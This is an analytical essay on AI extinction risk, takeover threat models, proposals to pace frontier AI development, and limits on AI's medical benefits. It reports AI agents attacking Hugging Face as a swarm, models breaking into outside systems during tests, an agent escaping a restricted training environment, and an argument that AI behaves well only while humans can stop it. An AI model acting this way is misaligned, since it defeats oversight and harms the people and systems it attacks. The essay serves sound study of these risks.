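Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Most published estimates are much lower. Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 this century. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

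All of these figures are judgements. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. The survey shows how unstable such judgements are. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about the same outcome, caused specifically by people's failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. One cause of a disaster can't be more likely than all its causes together, so at least one of these medians must be a poor guide to the real risk.

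Experts also disagree with forecasters about the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Even a low estimate of extinction risk can still favor waiting. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, which leaves roughly 0.008% a year for everything except AI. If safety improves by 10% a year, a planner who cares only about extinction should wait about 15 years, until the risk from AI is below 0.08%. With Ord's much higher figures, the wait was 23 years. For such a planner, the ratio of the AI risk to the other risks matters much more than whether both are high or low.

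### Would losing control mean extinction?

An AI takeover might leave many people alive. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that keeping humanity alive would take a minute share of a superintelligence's resources, so even a very slight concern for people could be enough for it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could die as a side effect of what the system builds, and that it would have a reason to eliminate them because they might build a rival. They also doubt that a slight concern for people would take a form people would like. Humans are fond of dogs, for example, but have bred some that can hardly breathe.

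Neither side has much evidence here. If Christiano is right, Bostrom's case for an early launch is stronger, but that matters less to someone concerned about existential risk. Permanent loss of control over the future would count as an existential catastrophe even if 8 billion people survived.

A second objection is that AI has done little damage so far. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Serious misconduct therefore seems very rare, at least in those transcripts. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, because they think a system does limited harm for as long as people can stop it. On their account, a good record during that time proves nothing. The problem is that no amount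 of good behaviour could then count against their theory. It is more useful to examine the steps in their argument that people can test, where the evidence is mixed. In the British scenarios, the attack rate rose from zero to 7% to 32% over successive OpenAI models, but was much lower in the Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Hugging Face could simply revoke the agents' passwords, partly because nobody depended on the agents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect shutting AI down to get harder as it comes to run power grids and other essential services, and as people lose the skills to take over again. They add that some users would fight a shutdown, as happens now when governments try to close illegal websites.

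The risk must also depend on how developers build AI. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed 200-fold in how often they attacked. If training caused that difference, developers have more control than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Bengio himself has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He and his critics therefore agree that some designs are safer than others, but disagree about whether companies will choose the safer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies may feel forced to give capable AI more and more work to get ahead of their rivals or keep pace with them. The leading companies were all selling agents in 2026, so the pessimists seem to be right on this point so far.

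### Misuse and concentrated power

People could also cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they tell it to. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In six hours it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Making the weapons would be harder than designing them. They also cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number enormously.

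A government or company with the best AI might use it to take power and keep it. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines did their work, a regime might never fall, and Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Solving the technical problem of making AI obey reliably doesn't remove this danger and could make it worse, because an obedient AI is more useful to a ruler. Bengio thinks the world would need institutions that don't yet exist to stop any one person, company or state from abusing such a system.

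A ruler with obedient machines also wouldn't need the public's labour or consent, and so would have little reason to share the life-extending treatments that Bostrom's calculations depend on.

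## The case for slowing AI without stopping it

Some people think that going without capable AI would lead to deaths and leave humanity exposed to other dangers, and that building it at full speed could be fatal. They want companies to keep developing it, but more slowly. Their most prominent spokesman in 2026 was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

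### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also calls building AI too fast reckless.

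He saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he didn't know what developers would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers far more to work with. He now believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

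Amodei gives two reasons for wanting that time. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He describes OpenAI's agents as a fanatically devoted collective. The investigators' evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, but a swarm could be dangerous without such devotion.

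He also wants to give the public time to deliberate. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Pacing in his sense doesn't halt training or technical progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

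Amodei still rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if it ever stopped believing this. He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train and guard their systems. He thinks developers can make that risk very small with the right choices.

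The 200-fold difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the British scenarios supports Amodei on the first point, but it doesn't show how small the risk can get, or how soon. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the fair complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the happy outcome without arguing for it. If safety needed ten more years, much of Amodei's case against a pause would no longer hold.

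### The three steps and the five principles

The September plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each leading company admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. An agreement between companies could conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from restricting their output together. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant a waiver, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

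In November he proposed five principles for a law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
- Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government paces the frontier itself.

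He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed. Companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### How each instrument works

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack policies its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. The proposals of late 2026 are at least specific enough to examine.

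**Embedded evaluators** get offices, badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they let outsiders find out whether a company that promised to slow down has done so.

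**Release conditions** require a company to show that a model is safe enough before proceeding. Amodei would let the government block internal training and use, as well as sales, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Covering internal activity matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Deciding what counts as unacceptable is difficult. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects contested judgement calls because risk assessment is still primitive, but would rather have a government make them than the companies.

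OpenAI wants companies to agree on a series of capability limits, each of which they could pass only after showing that they had enough safeguards. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

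Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but OpenAI wants limits on AI relative to people, and perplexity is a poor measure for that comparison. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small, early models predict the next word better than people do. Training a model to reason can also make it far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

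**A waiting period** stops a company from using a new model to improve later ones until a set time has passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency extend it. Researchers keep working during the wait, but with the older model. In an invented example, the new model would make them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the older model makes them 1.6 times as fast. After a 75-day wait, they would have done 80% of the work they could have done with the new model, which puts them 15 days behind. Five such waits, one for each generation of models, would put them 75 days behind, or 14 days if each wait lasted 14 days. Each wait delays research more as AI takes over more of the work, because an older model becomes a worse substitute for a new one.

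**A cap on computing power** limits how much of it a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, the share for capabilities research falls to 19%, the share for customers rises to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The data centres stay busy and the company has more to sell, so lenders should lose much less than they would in a halt. People could also make more use of the AI that already exists.

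Enforcing a waiting period or a cap depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Otherwise, a company could break a waiting period on machines that inspectors don't watch. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. SB 27, a California bill, would impose both a cap and a waiting period on the largest developers from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

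### How much time they would gain

Lifland, Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled several of these measures.

| Measure | What it puts back | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
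| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

Anthropic adopted both the 14-day wait and the six-week delay voluntarily. It announced the wait as an experiment, and it moved the start of pretraining, its next model's main training run, from November to January.

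The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has not promised to keep it in place that long. All the figures for the waits and the training delay are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean's one-year figure also assumes a start in January 2027, and they call it a rough estimate. The group prefers caps, so it would be useful for someone without a preferred policy to repeat the exercise.

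The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because research continues, and the training run can use whatever methods researchers find before it starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about Anthropic's position in the race, while the AI Futures Project is talking about when dangerous AI arrives, so both can be right.

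However, the estimates show a gap in Amodei's plan. He wants an extra year or two, but his waiting period would provide a few months. Of the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to his target, but he prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. That could gain years or no time at all, depending on what evidence the regulator accepts.

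A short delay would do little harm by the standards of the earlier sections, though. If capable AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a four-month delay would lead to about 21 million more deaths, or 0.25% of everyone alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.025 percentage points would be enough.

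### Critics who want to go further

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which requires agreement with China. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Larsen and Dean see even the year gained by a cap mainly as time to arrange something more lasting. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap takes effect at once and a waiting period does more in the long run.

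Häggström is blunter. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September proposal was like slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and that the driver needs to stop. He supposes there will be six more generations of models before the critical point. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and by the AI Futures Project's reasoning the real delay would be even shorter.

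Mowshowitz attacks the strategy behind the essays. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that others copy, which he calls a race to the top. He accepts that leading the field also speeds it up, and he concedes in a footnote that the example works to some extent even if Anthropic isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz concludes that racing for first place isn't worth the acceleration, especially as he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

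All these critics doubt that a few months are enough. If they are right about how long safety work will take, the modest measures still help, but mostly as practice for stricter ones.

### What other company leaders and the White House want

In July 2026, before either essay appeared, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for voluntary slowdowns. He said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

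Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees with much of this. He matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and he says progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how far it surpasses people. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment.

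Huamani (2026) collected the views of other leaders in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right and had proposed an industry-funded standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

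Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company can make its own models safe and has good reason to, because it faces heavy liability for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were already ensuring safety and that new laws were unnecessary.

Zuckerberg and Huang's argument works for ordinary failures. A company that sells an unreliable product loses customers, and one that injures people pays damages. The argument works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt firm can't pay, and not at all for extinction. It also fails when a careful company has rivals who are willing to take more risk. Their argument is stronger if they mean that a clumsy law could slow useful products without making anyone safer, which is a reason to design the law carefully.

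Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The administration has since moved some way towards outside checks. Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, but Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

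The administration and its critics also disagree about whether the US would lose to China if it slowed AI development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US could slow down without losing because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI.

### The charge of self-interest

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee. The suspicion is understandable because expensive safety rules are hardest on small rivals, an agreement among leading companies to slow down looks like a cartel, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if he could do nothing about it.

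The November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the new promises to cost much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one set of models and turned to refining them. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be egregious and that someone inside the company would probably expose it.

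The most awkward evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR was still gathering its data when Amodei called for a slowdown. Chan and Huamani report that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which would be sensible whether it favoured pacing or was guarding its lead.

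None of this proves that Amodei is insincere. He had named the acceleration as one of his reasons for concern, and he called for all the companies to slow down together. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended him by arguing that if he thinks AI is likelier to go well when Anthropic builds it than when a rival does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every company can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Anthropic announced its waiting period and training delay only after METR had published, and the AI Futures Project estimates that neither will change much.

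The charge of self-interest is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it is a weak argument against the rules Amodei proposes, because independent evaluators and audits of computing power are most useful when a company can't be trusted.

### Steering instead of slowing

Governments and companies could also follow McAleese's advice to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development.

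If a dangerous ability arrives in 24 months and the defence against it in 30, people are exposed for six months. If both take a quarter longer, the ability arrives after 30 months and the defence after 37.5, so the exposure grows to seven and a half months. On the original schedule, bringing the defence forward by six months would remove the exposure. A slowdown therefore helps only if it delays the dangerous ability while work on the defence continues. A cap on computing power can do both, since it frees chips for safety research.

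Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought apply the idea to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They expect some uses of AI to lower existential risk. AI could help officials foresee dangers and understand fast-moving events, help rival companies or countries negotiate and verify agreements, and do research on specific problems such as alignment or pandemic defence. Developers can produce these tools without waiting for general progress in AI, by collecting the right training data, building products around existing models and reserving computing power for them. Even a small head start could matter if it meant a defence was ready before the threat arrived.

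A company or a charity can begin this work without waiting for its rivals to agree, which is a big advantage over pacing. It also appeals to people who think any slowdown will lead to deaths. But some protective tools are dangerous in themselves. A model that can automate alignment research can probably automate much of the research that makes AI more powerful, and negotiating software could help conspirators as well as diplomats. Steering does little about loss of control if nobody yet knows how to defend against it.

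Where people do know, developing the tool may be easier than getting people to act on what it produces. In the earlier example of software flaws, better tools help defenders little if nobody installs the fixes.

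## Whether AI capability or human institutions limit the benefits

Hospitals that are slow to fix their computers may also be slow to adopt a new treatment, and a drug needs years of trials before any hospital can use it. The number of lives that would be lost by delaying AI therefore depends on trials and adoption as well as on the AI.

### What a year's delay would cost

Opponents of delay often attribute 62 million deaths, the world's annual total, to each year of waiting. That is right only if capable AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths and if getting AI a year later would delay every cure by a year. Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives nearly meets the first condition, but the second is harder to judge.

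Delaying capable AI can delay cures by just as long, even when trials are slow. Suppose a cure always takes ten years to get from an AI's design to patients. If capable AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, patients get the first cures in 2041 instead of 2040. They lose a full year of treatment, although the resulting deaths come a decade after the delay.

Delaying a stronger AI does little harm when drug candidates are already waiting for trials. Suppose trials can test 100 candidates a year and existing AI supplies 300. About 8% of candidates that enter human trials eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* (2025), so patients would get about 8 new drugs a year. If a stronger AI supplied 600 candidates, trials would still test only 100 and yield about 8 drugs. Delaying that AI would therefore cause no additional deaths until trial capacity grew.

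But the stronger AI might design better candidates. If 16 in 100 succeeded, patients would get 16 new drugs a year. A year's delay would then leave them 8 drugs behind, which is six months' progress at the new rate. More generally, if AI makes medicine advance $k$ times as fast, delaying AI by a year delays the later cures by

$$1-\frac{1}{k}\ \text{years}.$$

| How much faster AI makes medicine advance | Delay to later cures | Extra deaths if those cures would prevent half of all deaths | If they would prevent a tenth |
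|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 28 million | 5.6 million |
| 2 times | 6 months | 16 million | 3.1 million |
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 10 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.1 times | 1 month | 2.8 million | 0.6 million |

(These are totals over all later years, with deaths otherwise steady at 62 million a year. Many of them would fall decades after the delay.)

### Two forecasts for medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, and expects them to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He thinks there are limits to what intelligence can do, because cells grow at their own speed, some of the necessary data don't exist yet, and people are slow to change their laws and habits.

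Amodei bases his optimism on the history of biology. He thinks a few big discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress, and that scientists could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. He doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

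Amodei answers the objection that slow clinical trials would limit AI's benefits by arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Drugs with larger effects do need smaller trials. Let $d$ be a drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial with the usual error rates needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each group, so a drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 per group and one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

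Small trials can miss serious harms, however. If none of 50 patients dies of a side effect, the true risk of death could still be as high as 6%. Someone with months to live might accept that risk, but a healthy person who wants to age more slowly shouldn't. Ageing also takes decades to observe, as Amodei acknowledges.

In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei is more worried about regulators. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and that AI will overload that system unless governments reform it. The length of approval greatly affects his own forecast. In the first ten years of powerful AI, patients would get nine years' worth of the drugs it discovers if approval takes one year, but only two and a half years' worth if approval takes seven and a half.

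Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutional obstacles to determine how quickly AI brings benefits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people take decades to adopt AI for uses where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool that warns doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, made by the hospital records company Epic. Hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

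Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society benefits. They criticise AI executives who assume that superintelligence will remove all obstacles. They are just as critical of people who cite clinical trials as an obstacle without asking how to make drug testing faster.

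Both sides agree that trials are an obstacle and that governments should reform them, but they disagree about how much AI will help. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most obstacles eventually, for instance by developing cell and animal models good enough to replace some human testing. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI agents still do badly at open-ended work, and that in one of their tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading agents wrote. This evidence concerns the models of 2026, whereas Amodei is writing about a future system that can do such work. The more lasting objection is that someone will still have to change the law and recruit patients, however capable the AI is.

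Treatments also have to reach patients. Nearly five million children under five die each year, many from causes that doctors in rich countries can already prevent or treat. Amodei is less confident about this step. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says this would take a huge effort.

### Weak links

Economists say that a process has weak links if it needs every one of its tasks, so that doing one superbly can't make up for doing another badly. Charles Jones, who devised the Empty Planet model, has applied the idea to AI with Christopher Tonetti. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), output $Y$ depends on the amount $Y_i$ of each task:

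$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

Now suppose that machines can do some of the tasks without limit, and that those tasks account for a share $s$ of today's economy. Output rises by a factor of

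$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI could do half of all paid work without limit, about a third of the economy by value, output would rise by 19%. (The paper, still a draft, gives 18%.) But if $\sigma$ were 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output. The estimates therefore depend heavily on $\sigma$, which economists can only infer from past data.

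Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more and more tasks, including research. If AI continues past trends, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income really means that the model has broken down.)

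Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model using ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, their minimum figure for how much faster machines have improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The prediction of earlier automation could well be right about office work, since METR's time horizons are doubling every few months, but it is harder to believe about nursing or about trials that have to follow patients for years.

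Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they slow its benefits, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else wouldn't do much for growth, but it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. On this account, some of the dangers would come well before most of the benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's reasoning on growth, although it expects AI's capabilities to keep rising very rapidly.

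### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. But human trials and approval take a median of 8.3 years, so at Insilico's speed the whole process would still take about 10 years instead of 13.

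The drug, rentosertib, entered human trials in 2021. A later trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, and *Redefining drug discovery* (2026) reports that they tolerated the drug well and that higher doses worked better. These results are encouraging, but rentosertib still needs a large confirmatory trial.

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. It may not count as an AI-discovered drug, because its discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI the process must involve.

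Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 tests for a benefit in patients, and Phase 3 confirms it in a larger trial. Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted how many AI-discovered drugs had passed the first two. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their count, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

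*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether the target matters to the disease, which AI doesn't yet predict any better than people do. Verge Genomics found this out with a drug for the nerve disease ALS that its AI had identified. The drug never got beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

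If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 50% to 87.5% and changed nothing else, 14 of every 100 candidates would win approval instead of 8. By the earlier formula, delaying that improvement by a year would delay later cures by about five months. ProMarket says that Boston Consulting Group also expects a positive but modest effect. The true effect could be even smaller, because more drugs would pass Phase 1 and compete for places in the larger, more expensive trials that follow. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) also cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

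More recent figures look similar. The research firm IQVIA (2026) found that AI-assisted drugs from smaller companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years. Across the whole industry, development times lengthened to match their worst level of the past decade. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports a count, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, of 117 AI-assisted drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had finished Phase 1, and only eight had finished Phase 2.

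All of this evidence lags far behind the technology. Rentosertib entered trials the year before ChatGPT appeared, so its results are weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could design, and even weaker evidence about capable AI. Unless trials get faster, doctors won't know until the 2030s how good most of today's designs are.

### Offices and governments

Gains are also smaller across the whole economy than for the workers who use AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in American surveys from late 2024 that people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Most workers didn't use it, so the saving across all workers was only 1.4%. Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of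 his choices of data and got 0.7 points. Both forecasts are for AI that helps with some tasks and would be far too low for AI that could do nearly all of them.

Governments may adopt AI more slowly than firms. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector because it struggles to hire technical staff, buys software through slow procedures and runs old computer systems. She worries most about the government's ability to respond to AI's dangers, but the gap can also delay AI's benefits. If drug companies use AI to prepare three times as many applications but the FDA reviews them at its old speed, the extra applications will have to wait for review.

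Federal agencies are catching up in their use of AI, though from a low base. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, looked at 11 agencies and found that their uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This count doesn't measure whether any of the uses saved time. Vaintrob wants the government to adopt AI sooner, partly because an agency that waits until it is desperate will probably adopt it badly.

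### What delay cost in nuclear power and medicine

People who think excessive caution kills often cite nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal, which pollutes the air. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that when Germany closed reactors after 2011, power stations burning fossil fuels filled most of the gap, and the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Peter Lang (2017) estimated that the slowdown in reactor building caused up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide, but he assumed that rapid early progress would otherwise have continued for decades.

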